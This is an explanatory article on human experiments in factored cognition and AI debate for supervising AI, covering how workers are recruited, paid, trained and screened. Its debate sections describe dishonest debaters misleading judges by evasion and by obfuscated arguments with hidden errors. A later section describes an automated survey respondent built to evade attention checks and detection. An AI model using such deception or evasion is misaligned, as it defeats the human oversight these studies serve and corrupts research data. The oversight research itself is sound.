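# Recruitment, training and practice effects among human decomposition workers

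## What human workers do in a decomposition experiment

In a human decomposition experiment, a group of people work on one hard problem in small pieces, with each person seeing a single piece and little or nothing of the rest. Researchers want to know whether the group can reach answers that no member could have reached alone in the same few minutes, and whether the procedure is dependable enough for people to use it to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, ran most of the direct experiments between 2018 and 2020. Other groups have run closely related experiments up to 2026, in which people with limited information judge the arguments of better-informed experts.

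Decomposition experiments test factored cognition, which means solving a hard cognitive task by splitting it into small pieces that people can work on without knowing the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the web page that introduces the project, illustrates the hope behind this idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer can answer a certain set of questions in 15 minutes. If they could also hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each had 15 minutes of their own but returned their answers instantly, they could answer more questions. If every copy also had 100 assistants, the second level would have 10,000 assistants with 2,500 hours between them, though nobody would spend more than 15 minutes on anything. The question is which problems such an arrangement could solve, and which it could not solve however large it grew.

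Decomposition is attractive for AI safety because a person who cannot tell whether an AI system's long report is right may still be able to check one step of its reasoning. Ought argued in a May 2018 talk that if people have approved every step, a bad outcome can come about only through a chain of steps that people endorsed. Ought called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than checking final results alone. The steps could also serve as training data. Researchers would record what people do with each small piece and train a model to do the same. The model would then take over work from people so that the next round could be larger. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this scheme, called iterated amplification.

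The AI systems of the time could not do the work, so people played the machines' parts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) makes the case for this approach. Language models could not yet argue or reason well in ordinary language, but researchers could already study the open questions about human judgment by using people instead. Designers of computer interfaces have long used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person operates a supposedly automatic system, though here the substitution is no secret. By 2026, part of the original reason for using people no longer applied. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, argue both sides of each question before human judges. Better models still leave open whether a person who sees only a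 little can decide well based on it.

### One question and three workers

Ought collected estimation questions to train a language model to split them, and one also makes a good small example for people: how many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog? Ought split this into finding the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then dividing the first by the second. The workers and numbers that follow are invented.

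The first worker opens a workspace and sees the frog question, which is the root question. She can reply to it, make notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions. She asks two subquestions, "What is the volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*?" and "What is the volume of a typical animal cell?" The software sends each to a different worker, who sees only that question. The second worker looks up the frog's length, treats it as a cylinder and returns "about 50 cubic millimetres". The third worker returns "about 2,000 cubic micrometres". Both answers appear in the first worker's workspace. She converts 50 cubic millimetres into 50 billion cubic micrometres, divides by 2,000 and replies that the frog has about 25 million cells.

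Each of the three workers has completed one node, which is one piece of the split task, including the limited text the worker sees and the answer the worker returns. The root question and everything below it form a tree. The second worker could have extended the tree by asking two more people for the frog's length and width. In Ought's design, each workspace has a budget that the worker divides among the subquestions, which keeps the tree from growing without end. To pass on something too long to type, such as a whole book, a worker can include a pointer, which is a reference the receiver may open. The protocol is the set of written rules for who sees what, what they may send, and how answers combine.

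The point of the design is to isolate workers from one another, but that isolation is easy to lose. In Ought's first informal trials, in 2018, one person at Ought filled in a whole tree, and so knew at every node what all the other nodes were for. Ought planned sessions with about five participants partly to find out how much harder the work becomes when people are actually isolated.

Ought built two web applications for this kind of work, Mosaic and Relay. Mosaic is designed for trees like the one in the frog example. It assigns workspaces to people and limits their time or the number of characters they may read and write. Relay uses one shared workspace instead of a tree. Workers take turns at it, typically for ten minutes each, and leave notes for whoever comes next.

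### Producing an answer and checking one

The first worker in the frog example is a decomposer, who decides how to split a question and combines the answers to its parts. This is factored generation, in which the group splits a task to produce its answer. The resulting trees of subquestions grow quickly, and researchers learn nothing from many of the branches, such as looking up the length of a frog. Ought therefore added a role called the oracle, a participant with the full background material and an unlimited budget. The oracle directly answers the subquestions that would give the least evidence about decomposition, which leaves ordinary workers with the branches where the method might fail.

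In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, in which a group of workers produces an answer, to factored evaluation, in which the group splits up the work of checking someone else's answer. Ought illustrates the difference with the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" A worker doing factored generation has to list the nouns, while a worker doing factored evaluation only has to choose the better of two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat". If the sentence were "The dog chased a ball", for example, the better answer would be "dog", even though it leaves out "ball".

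Ought gave several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, it is wasteful to rebuild that ability from small pieces. Evaluation also suits the training of AI systems better, because evaluators can compare any two answers a system might produce, whereas a worked example shows one good answer but not how bad the others are.

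The evaluation experiments use different workers, called judges and experts. A judge has limited information and decides which answer or claim is right. An expert has seen the full material, and the researchers may assign an expert to argue honestly or to mislead. In Ought's 2019 version, the root question asked what the author of a music review thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One offered an honest answer, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong one. Neither could falsify a quotation or its position in the text, so the judge could rely on both.

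The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question opened a new node in the tree, where a different judge had to decide which of the two experts' replies was the honest one. That judge could ask questions too, and the tree kept branching until a judge chose without asking any. Judges higher in the tree therefore received wrong choices from below as if they were facts. The trees became very large. One ran for more than two months without reaching a decision at the root, after 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 participants.

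Ought (2020) also tried a fixed form of the task, in which an expert wrote out a whole argument in advance. The argument had a main claim about a film review, subclaims supporting it and quotations supporting the subclaims. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step and estimated, for instance, how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Nobody had to think of a good question during the session. The claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

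### Debate and consultancy

In 2019, Ought kept its trees to a manageable size by having the honest and the misleading expert agree on a single path to explore and defer to each other on the rest. This comes close to debate, a protocol in which two experts argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems, on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They came up with it while trying to understand iterated amplification. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. If judges do as well in consultancy as in debate, the opposing expert has not helped them.

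An example from Irving and colleagues shows the exact connection with decomposition. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about one million. A judge has time to test one number but not all of them. Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent Bob points to a half where it is. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge has only had to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime, which is easy.

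The full tree behind Alice's claim has a million end points, and the debate has reached only one of them. Debate and factored cognition both assume that a hard question can be broken into pieces that a person with limited knowledge can judge correctly, so evidence about how well people judge a narrow disputed claim is relevant to both. However, a judge in a debate usually reads the whole exchange before deciding, while a judge in factored evaluation sees one step of it. Irving and colleagues themselves also doubted that every kind of reasoning can be narrowed down as easily as a sum, since many judgments depend on weighing several lines of evidence together.

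### Why the score is hard to read

These experiments normally score people by the share of questions they answer correctly. Michael and colleagues reported that their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their 19 participants were all employees of New York University during the study, and 12 belonged to its undergraduate debate team. Carro and colleagues used 507 people without expertise in the subjects under debate. In their main debate experiment, judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The tasks differed too much for the gap between 84% and 57.6% to measure a difference between the two groups of people. The New York judges received verified quotations from a story that settled the question, whereas Carro and colleagues had no such text, drew their questions from science and technology, and aimed for about half their judges to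 start from a false belief.

Carro and colleagues also tried different AI models as judges, keeping the debaters and set of topics the same. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from a similar 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be chance (p = .068), but if it is real, a judge's prior knowledge is a poor guide to how well it will use an argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offered a guess in 2019 that could explain the difference. Debate may amplify judges' strengths and weaknesses, helping those above some level of ability and harming those below it. If so, changing the judge could turn a working protocol into a harmful one.

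Besides ability, a score depends on the protocol and on the workers' training, practice and conventions. Any of these can improve the final answer, and the score does not show which one did. In the frog example, suppose the third worker had replied "about 15", meaning the width of a cell in micrometres, and the first worker had taken it for a volume. A protocol that required a unit with every number would have prevented the mistake. A biologist in the first worker's place might have noticed it through ability alone. Training, meaning the instructions, examples and tests that workers get before they begin, could have included a warning about units. A worker on her thirtieth estimate might have looked for the unit out of habit, which is a practice effect. In a team that always wrote volumes in cubic micrometres, the missing unit would have done no harm, because the members shared a convention,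 a habit that lets workers infer more from a message than is written in it.

The theory largely leaves out the effects of recruitment, training and practice. In a 2018 talk, Ought modelled the human worker as a fixed rule that turns what is on the screen into an action, with nothing carried over from one workspace to the next. The speaker also treated all the humans as essentially identical for simplicity, but added that this "is obviously false". Real workers remember what they did in earlier workspaces, and by the end of that year Ought had concluded from its early sessions that it wanted a mostly persistent group of participants who could become expert at splitting questions.

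Such a group carries over two kinds of memory, and both raise the score. One is general skill, such as having learned to state units. This is harmless to the purpose of the experiment because a trained AI system could also have it. The other is knowledge of the specific problem that the protocol meant to keep from the worker. If the second worker remembers from an earlier node that the root question is about counting cells, his work is contaminated.

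Both failures and successes in decomposition experiments are hard to interpret. Ought pointed out that a tree of workspaces can in principle carry out any algorithm, so a group fails because its short pieces of work did not add up to a suitable method. Other workers might have found one, or the same workers might have found one a month later. When a group succeeds, the workers may have already known the answer. Asked how many cells a small frog has, a tree staffed by biologists might return 25 million simply because the first of them already knew the rough number.

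## Recruiting researchers, volunteers, crowd workers, contractors and experts

Decomposition experiments have drawn their workers from several pools: the researchers themselves, volunteers interested in the research, crowd workers who do short paid tasks on an online platform, and contractors hired for weeks or months. Teams have also looked for experts when a role needs knowledge of a field or skill in argument. The choice affects how far a result applies, because the people who eventually supervise AI systems will not be the experiment's participants. They would have little use for a protocol that only its inventors can operate, but a protocol that fails with hurried crowd workers might still work with trained staff.

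### From volunteers to contractors at Ought

Ought started with a few people who already understood what amplification was, how it was supposed to work and what problem it addressed. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, defended this choice in an online discussion in 2019, arguing that busywork is easy to produce and uninformative. The early sessions were meant to give the team good feedback on the set-up, and the answers to the questions hardly mattered. The set-up was changing from week to week, and the biggest change was the switch to factored evaluation. Stuhlmüller thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining the set-up and expand at any earlier point.

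A participant who knows the purpose of a session can report that a subquestion couldn't be answered within the character limit, or that a rule rewarded a silly tactic. A stranger will probably guess, submit and move on. If the rules were flawed, a thousand nodes from strangers would have cost a lot of money and taught Ought little more than one colleague could have pointed out in an afternoon.

The drawback of using insiders is that they know the hypothesis. Someone who hopes that decomposition works may try harder at a dull node, or make sense of a badly worded subquestion by guessing what its writer meant. Both are legitimate, but they make it hard to generalize a success to people without that background. Failures are easier to generalize, because if people who understand the method and want it to work cannot finish a tree, there is little reason to expect more from people who have never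 heard of it.

Volunteers share some of these advantages, since they take part out of interest. Evidence from another setting suggests that interest can matter more than a wage. On a public table of computer science professors that anyone may edit, unpaid contributors' accuracy was 1.9 times higher than that of paid crowd workers for facts that were hard to find, and 1.5 times higher for facts that required knowledge of the field. But unpaid contributors choose what to edit, and presumably choose what they know, whereas a volunteer in a decomposition experiment has to take whichever node comes up. Volunteers can also leave a tree half-finished without losing anything.

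In the same discussion, Stuhlmüller announced that Ought would next run longer and more frequent experiments, with contractors instead of volunteers. By October 2019 more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week, and Ought had someone helping to manage the contractor network and the logistics of the experiments. Participants averaged about two and a half hours a week each, so this was a small regular job for them. That was enough to keep trees running but less suited to inventing good ways of splitting questions, which Ought thought needed concentrated time from a few people and benefited from a background in probability and logic.

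The size of the pool also limits how well a team can isolate its workers. In the tree that ran for more than two months, each participant completed almost nine assignments on average. With so few people per tree, someone will inevitably see the same problem again. A crowd platform can supply a new person for every node, which a contractor network of that size could not do.

| Pool | Ability and motivation | Availability and cost | Knowledge of the hypothesis | What a result can and cannot show |
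|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Understand the method and want to find its faults | Very few; every session takes time from other research | Complete | Finds faults quickly; a success may depend on inside knowledge |
| Volunteers | Interested and often able, but free to leave | No wages; irregular hours | Often considerable | Shows whether willing people can follow the rules; says little about people who would not volunteer |
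| Crowd workers | Very mixed; many want to finish fast | Hundreds of people at a few dollars each | Usually little | Shows how a short, clear judgment goes among many people; cannot show what sustained effort would achieve |
| Contractors | The team can select and train them | Dozens of people; continuing wages and management | Grows the longer they stay | Shows what a practised staff can do; may not hold for newcomers |
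| Experts | Know the field or argue well | Scarce and expensive | Depends on what the team tells them | Shows whether a protocol withstands a capable opponent; cannot show how a lay judge would do |

A crowd can supply judges for a debate, but not the skilled debaters it also needs, such as the university debaters whom Michael and colleagues recruited. Showing one transcript to a hundred judges gives a precise estimate of how people react to that transcript, but it doesn't increase the number of debates or of people able to conduct them.

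### Three groups of judges at OpenAI

The clearest case of a team changing the pool it recruited from comes from OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The main researchers, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, wanted a procedure that would let non-experts get correct and helpful answers from experts.

The team originally planned to have two debaters take turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters, then show the transcripts to a large number of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The first was judges' accuracy before they had seen any information. The second, which was harder to beat, was judges' accuracy after reading a single explanation for either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

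The workers hurried, and screening for clever people on the platform did not solve the problem, because they also tried to finish as fast as they could. The team suspected that judges needed to talk with the debaters instead of only reading what they had written, so it brought in better judges who could question both sides. Some of these judges were very able and well motivated and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

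A dishonest debater who was asked to defend a weak point could ignore the request, pretend not to understand it, or call the question ambiguous and reply with a new one. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. A dishonest debater could also set the terms of the discussion by splitting the problem up in a misleading way and filling in the parts with statements that were each true. The honest debater then spent the debate attacking that framework, which seemed to work less well than presenting their own case.

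Using better judges did not fix the protocol. The new judges were more able and more motivated than the crowd workers, had more time, and could ask questions. If they had succeeded, nobody could have told which of these differences was responsible. But they failed despite all these advantages, so hurried or incapable judges cannot have been the whole explanation for the problems with the crowd version. The result is less informative about the debaters, because an honest debater who was bad at exposing evasion would have produced much the same failure, however good the judge.

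After this the team mostly stopped using outside judges and debaters and tested new rules internally. The mechanisms still had many faults that were easy to find, and using outside participants to find them would have been expensive. The team settled on short, confusing problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. It aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. As the rules grew stricter, debaters had to narrow each dispute to one claim, and could cross-examine an opponent about what an earlier statement meant.

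A target of 90% suits a small pool of good judges because checking it takes few judgments. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time under one protocol and 70% under another. An experiment would need about 360 independent judgments per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary significance test. At an hour each, those judgments would take roughly 700 hours, or nearly five weeks of the total time Ought's participants were contributing in October 2019. Ten debates are enough for a rough check against the 90% target, because judges who are right 60% of the time would get nine or more of ten right only about 5% of the time. Barnes has since argued for experiments of this kind, with well-trained judges who engage deeply and a high standard for success. Testing for a statistically significant gain over a baseline requires so many examples that each one has to be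 quick and shallow.

Bringing the work in-house exposed a different problem. In one debate about water squirting from pipes, Barnes played both sides. One researcher fits the theory better than two strangers would, because the theory assumes that the opponents are copies of one AI system and know everything the other knows. The dishonest side used an argument based on the Bernoulli principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, so the honest side had no specific error to point out.

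This turned out to be a general weakness. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can produce such arguments deliberately. The debater argues for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. The result is a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, and it looks much like a long honest argument. When the researchers wrote out parts of honest arguments for comparison, each tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. To favour the honest side at the end points, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers considered probably unreasonable.

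No recruitment policy could have supplied such a judge. Better experts might find the hidden error more often, so the quality of the honest debater limits what these experiments can show. But debate is meant to supervise systems that will construct arguments no one can search exhaustively, so hiring cleverer physicists would only postpone the problem. Barnes and Christiano thought that machine learning experiments or theoretical research were probably a better way to pursue their next ideas than further human experiments.

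### What different kinds of pay reward

The Mechanical Turk workers had good reason to hurry, since such platforms pay a fixed sum per item and workers earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) checked three surveys that paid everyone a flat rate based on the United Kingdom minimum wage. Given the time they took, 76.5% of the workers earned more than the intended hourly wage and 23.5% earned less. Some of those who earned less may have taken longer because they were careful.

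A bonus for correct answers can still favor hasty work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge earns $1 for each node. A quick guess takes two minutes and is right 55% of the time, while careful work takes eight minutes and is right 85% of the time. The hasty judge earns $30 an hour and the careful one $7.50. Adding a bonus for each correct answer widens the gap, because in an hour the hasty judge gets 16 or 17 answers right and the careful judge gets about six. The bonus rewards care only if the experimenter also limits the number of nodes. With ten nodes each, the careful judge works an hour longer and gets three more answers right on average, so a bonus of $5 for each correct answer would pay $15 for the extra hour.

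Hourly pay gives workers less reason to rush, but it also lets them slack off without losing pay. In *Asymmetric Information in Labor Contracts*, Herbst (2024) gave data-entry workers a choice between a standard piece rate and an hourly wage that varied at random. Some of those who accepted the hourly wage then received a raise, before starting work, to the highest wage on offer. Comparing people who worked for the same wage but had accepted different offers separated the contract's effect on output from differences in who chose it. Hourly pay reduced the value of a worker's output by 6.39% of the average. There was also evidence that less productive workers were more inclined to take the hourly wage, so the choice of pay scheme also affects who is recruited.

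A loss of about 6% seems acceptable where the alternative is judges who barely read the argument. But data entry is easy to check, and nobody has a comparable figure for splitting questions or judging debates. Paying more without changing the form of payment may not help much. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues ran an experiment with 359 Mechanical Turk workers and found that neither the initial pay nor later raises substantially affected performance.

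Experts' pay is part of the protocol as well as a way to attract and motivate them. OpenAI's team gave the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers, as does an AI system trained on the approval of lay judges. An experiment that pays all its experts by the hour may therefore make the protocol look better than it is, since nobody gains by deceiving the judge. Paying only for winning creates a different distortion. OpenAI's rules let human debaters return to an earlier round if an opponent's answer to a question had surprised them, so a debater who expected to lose could have stalled forever. The team relied on good faith to prevent this, which is easier to ask of colleagues than of strangers competing for a prize.

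### Crowd workers who use language models

When OpenAI tried Mechanical Turk in 2019, hurried workers could at worst skim and guess. Language models have since let such workers be both quick and accurate. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model for a summarising task. More recent figures vary greatly with the platform and detection method.

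Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, which specialises in research participants. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and browser tab switches in July and August 2025. They found signs of model use in the answers of 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. All participants had approval rates above 98%, and the survey paid $1.25, or $15 an hour, so good reputations and decent pay had not prevented model use. The researchers could not independently confirm who had used a model, or distinguish a worker who used one to polish a sentence from one who pasted in a whole answer.

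Asking people on Prolific not to use AI reduced the number who did from four in 50 to zero, but four is too few to say much. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced model use but produced worse data, plausibly because some workers never intended to write careful answers themselves, whether or not they could use a model.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) covers three studies with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter it, about 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a gap of 1.5 would put the average member of this group ahead of about 93% of honest participants. Researchers have long had ways of noticing careless workers, who lower a result, but a worker using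 a model raises it and looks like an excellent recruit.

Researchers often fail to notice when crowd workers use language models to write their answers, or are unsure what to do about it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 reported seeing answers from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% did, which suggests that less experienced researchers were missing some. The usual clues were a machine-like style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which is proof. Six of the 44 left such answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI for parts of the survey itself.

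An automated respondent can replace the person entirely. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one on OpenAI's o4-mini model with a prompt of about 500 words. It keeps track of an invented identity and its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with plausible mistakes, so a check for pasted text would miss it. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

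Whether many such systems are at work is a separate matter. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that watches its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The measurements that followed disagree:

| Study | Mechanical Turk | Prolific | Other platforms | Reason for caution |
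|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) | 11–16% | 1% or less | 1% or less | Prolific funded it and built the detection tool |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) | about 40% | 6% | up to 41% across the seven platforms tested | 2.4% of verified humans also failed the tests |

The lower figures come from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which covered 5,200 respondents. Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), that outsiders could not verify the claims because Prolific had not released its tool. The suspicious responses were also poor, which fits scripted bots better than capable language models. The higher figures come from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across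 online survey platforms*, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) gives rates for individual platforms. Both studies make Mechanical Turk look like a bad place to recruit. They do not settle whether automated respondents are rare or merely uncommon elsewhere, and the answer may already have changed. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson reported that CloudResearch, a competitor of Prolific, had begun to detect fully autonomous systems on its own platforms after months of finding none. CloudResearch also has a commercial interest in the subject.

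Human carelessness and fraud are probably still a larger problem than AI. In the Prolific-funded study, differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than the effect of either agents or people using models. Platforms that recruit their own members produced the best data and cost the least once the researchers counted only data of acceptable quality. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues investigated Mechanical Turk accounts that others might have taken for bots. When these respondents saw pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% gave the Indian English name. Video interviews confirmed that they were people, many with limited English. A node depends on a stranger understanding a short and sometimes awkward piece of text, so a worker who struggles with the language can ruin it without using AI.

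Model use is nevertheless the more damaging problem for a study of unaided people. A judge may be allowed to read only a little of a music review, but if they paste the node into a chatbot, they get help from a model that may have been trained on the whole review or on hundreds like it. The answer then reflects the model's knowledge, so the reading restriction no longer limits what the answer is based on. Workers who consult the same model may also make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

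Model use also biases comparisons between protocols, since people are more likely to use a model when the work is hard. In another invented example, unaided judges are right 60% of the time in both debate and consultancy, and judges who use a model are right 90% of the time. If 20% of judges use one in consultancy and 5% do so in debate, the experimenter records 66% accuracy for consultancy and 61.5% for debate. The difference would come entirely from the judges' choice of when to use a model.

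Crowd workers used to have the advantage of not knowing the hypothesis. Westwood showed that an automated respondent could work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it. A team that wants unaided judgments has good reason to return to contractors it knows, or to people working in a supervised room, and accept fewer participants. It could also study people and models working together, which may be closer to how supervision will happen in practice. Every worker should then have the same model under the same rules, and the team needs to test the model alone to find out what the people contributed.

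## Instructions, screening tests and training

New recruits have to learn what a node is and what a good answer to one looks like. A team usually gives them written instructions and some worked examples, then a qualification test. Those who pass practise under supervision before they move on to real nodes, and the team keeps checking a sample of their work. Each stage can raise the final score, partly because people learn and partly because those doing badly leave, and it is important to distinguish the two effects. Most of the evidence comes from projects that paid crowd workers to split questions or label text for use with language models.

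### What instructions add to a protocol

In an invented example, three judges see a node from an argument about a film review. The claim is that the reviewer recommends the film, and the two subclaims are that the reviewer praises the lead actor and that the ending surprised the reviewer. The instruction is "Rate this argument from 0 to 100." Ana gives it 80 because it is easy to follow. Ben gives it 25 because he doubts that the ending surprised anyone. Chloe gives it 40 because plenty of bad reviews praise an actor. Each judge has answered a different question, so their average of 48 doesn't measure any single quality of the argument.

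A more precise instruction would be "Assume that both subclaims are true. How likely is the main claim, from 0 to 100? Ignore the quality of the writing." Ana and Ben would then be answering the same question as Chloe, and the three might answer 45, 50 and 40, even though none of them has become a better judge. The instruction leaves the truth of the subclaims to other nodes, as the tree requires, so the team can combine the answers sensibly.

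The team might also tell judges to try, before answering, to imagine a review in which both subclaims are true and the main claim is false. This strategy is probably a good one for arguments on any subject. If the team gives this advice, it becomes part of the protocol being tested, and the team should publish it along with the character limits and the rule for combining answers. Otherwise another team could copy the tree, leave out the advice and wrongly conclude that the original result was a fluke.

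Advice can also fit the test too closely. Suppose the team reviewed its mistakes, noticed that misleading arguments in the test set often relied on praise for an actor, and told judges to give all such arguments less than 30. Accuracy would rise because the rule was derived from the test's own answers. Trying the advice on new arguments, preferably about something other than films, would expose the problem. Imagining counterexamples should still help there, but the rule about actors would be useless. A team that revises its instructions partway through a study, as Ought did with its judges, also needs new items, because those that prompted the revision can no longer test it.

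Instructions can also restrict what workers write. For *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) paid Mechanical Turk workers to split questions into steps, and collected 83,978 decompositions in a dataset called BREAK. For instance, "How many touchdowns were scored overall?" becomes "Return touchdowns" followed by "Return the number of #1", where #1 is the result of the first step. Every step had to follow a template for one of 13 operations, such as filtering a list or comparing numbers. Workers could use only words from the question, references to earlier steps and 66 common words such as "if" and "for each". They never saw the database, picture or text that contained the answer.

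These restrictions made the work uniform enough for a computer program to interpret. In a sample of 350 decompositions, the program produced a fully accurate formal version of 93.1%. But the restrictions also suited questions whose wording already indicates the steps. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced the StrategyQA dataset, contrasts these with questions that leave the steps implicit. The wording of "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" makes clear what to compare. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" takes the same steps, but the worker has to think of comparing dates. A BREAK worker would have struggled even to write those steps down, because the question contains neither "alive" nor "invented". Ought's frog question similarly doesn't mention dividing one volume by another.

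StrategyQA therefore did not limit its questions to predefined patterns of decomposition. This may not produce much variety by itself, though. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* also warns that crowd workers often fall into repetitive patterns.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a project that summarised sections of a book and then summarised the summaries. Because the higher-level work depended on the lower-level summaries, workers needed instructions about how far to trust them. The project treated the model-written summaries from the lower level as ground truth. Without such a rule, one worker might try to repair a summary that looked wrong, while another might penalise a higher-level summary for faithfully repeating the mistake. With the rule, errors pass into higher-level summaries without any worker being at fault. A reader who did not know about the rule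 could easily blame the workers for a weakness of the protocol.

### Learning from examples and from other people's work

Written rules often leave people unsure how much work the researchers want, and an example can make this clear. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of preparing Mechanical Turk workers for difficult web searches. The questions typically required several searches, and workers had to write down the steps they took. The researchers assigned 1,872 people in rotation to five groups, one of which went straight to the five test questions while the others did two training tasks first.

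| Training | Test answers correct | Finished every task | Training cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Solving two extra questions | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Solving two extra questions, then seeing an expert's solutions | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions produced the largest gain and was the cheapest kind of training. It was significantly better than no training, but not significantly better than checking other workers' solutions. Differences in dropout cannot easily explain the gain over no training, because almost the same share of both groups finished. People who solved extra questions dropped out at a much higher rate. Those who remained were presumably unusually persistent, but they still did worse than the people who had read two expert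 solutions.

The test questions were quite different from the training questions, so workers cannot simply have taken the answers from the examples. The examples seem to have shown them how thorough to be. The two expert solutions were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long. Workers who had read them wrote an average of 625 characters per question, compared with 492 in the untrained group, and spent over a minute longer on each. They rated the training most helpful for understanding the task and least helpful for their general ability to search.

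People who split questions would probably imitate examples in the same way. If every example in the instructions has three subquestions, workers are likely to write about three subquestions themselves. A researcher could then mistake the effect of the examples for a natural tendency to split problems into three. Giving different workers examples with different numbers of subquestions would reveal this effect.

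Workers can also copy the examples they are shown. In *MoNaCo*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) guarded against this while collecting questions that take a long time to answer, such as whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. They asked crowd workers to write questions that would interest a particular invented person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. Each worker saw five sample questions, all written for unrelated people, so that paraphrasing them would not help. A decomposition experiment could likewise take its examples from topics that do not appear in the test.

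A new kind of task may have no expert to write examples, so Doroudi and colleagues looked for a way to train workers on each other's solutions. They had noticed that people did better after checking a long solution than a short one, whether or not its answer was right. In a second experiment, people who checked one short and one long solution were right 59% of the time, the same as those who read expert examples. Those who checked an unselected pair were right 57% of the time. Doroudi and colleagues also reported 69% accuracy for 34 workers who had checked a medium-length solution followed by a long one, but they picked out this group after collecting the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the figure.

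### Qualification tests and the people they remove

Anyone in the United States could take the qualification test for BREAK. Applicants had to study the instructions and decompose ten questions, which the researchers had chosen so that each of the 13 operations came up at least once. Wolfson and colleagues accepted the 64 people who got at least eight right, but did not report how many took the test. A total of 80 would suggest that most people can learn to split questions in this format, while 2,000 would suggest that few can, or that few bother to read the instructions.

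An invented example shows how much a test like this can change a score. Suppose 100 people apply to work on an experiment. Under its protocol, 40 of them get nodes right 90% of the time and the other 60 get them right half the time. Without a test, their average score is 66%. If the test requires eight correct answers out of ten, about 37 of the stronger group and about three of the weaker group pass. The average among those who pass is about 87%, which is 21 points higher even though nobody has learned anything and the protocol is the same.

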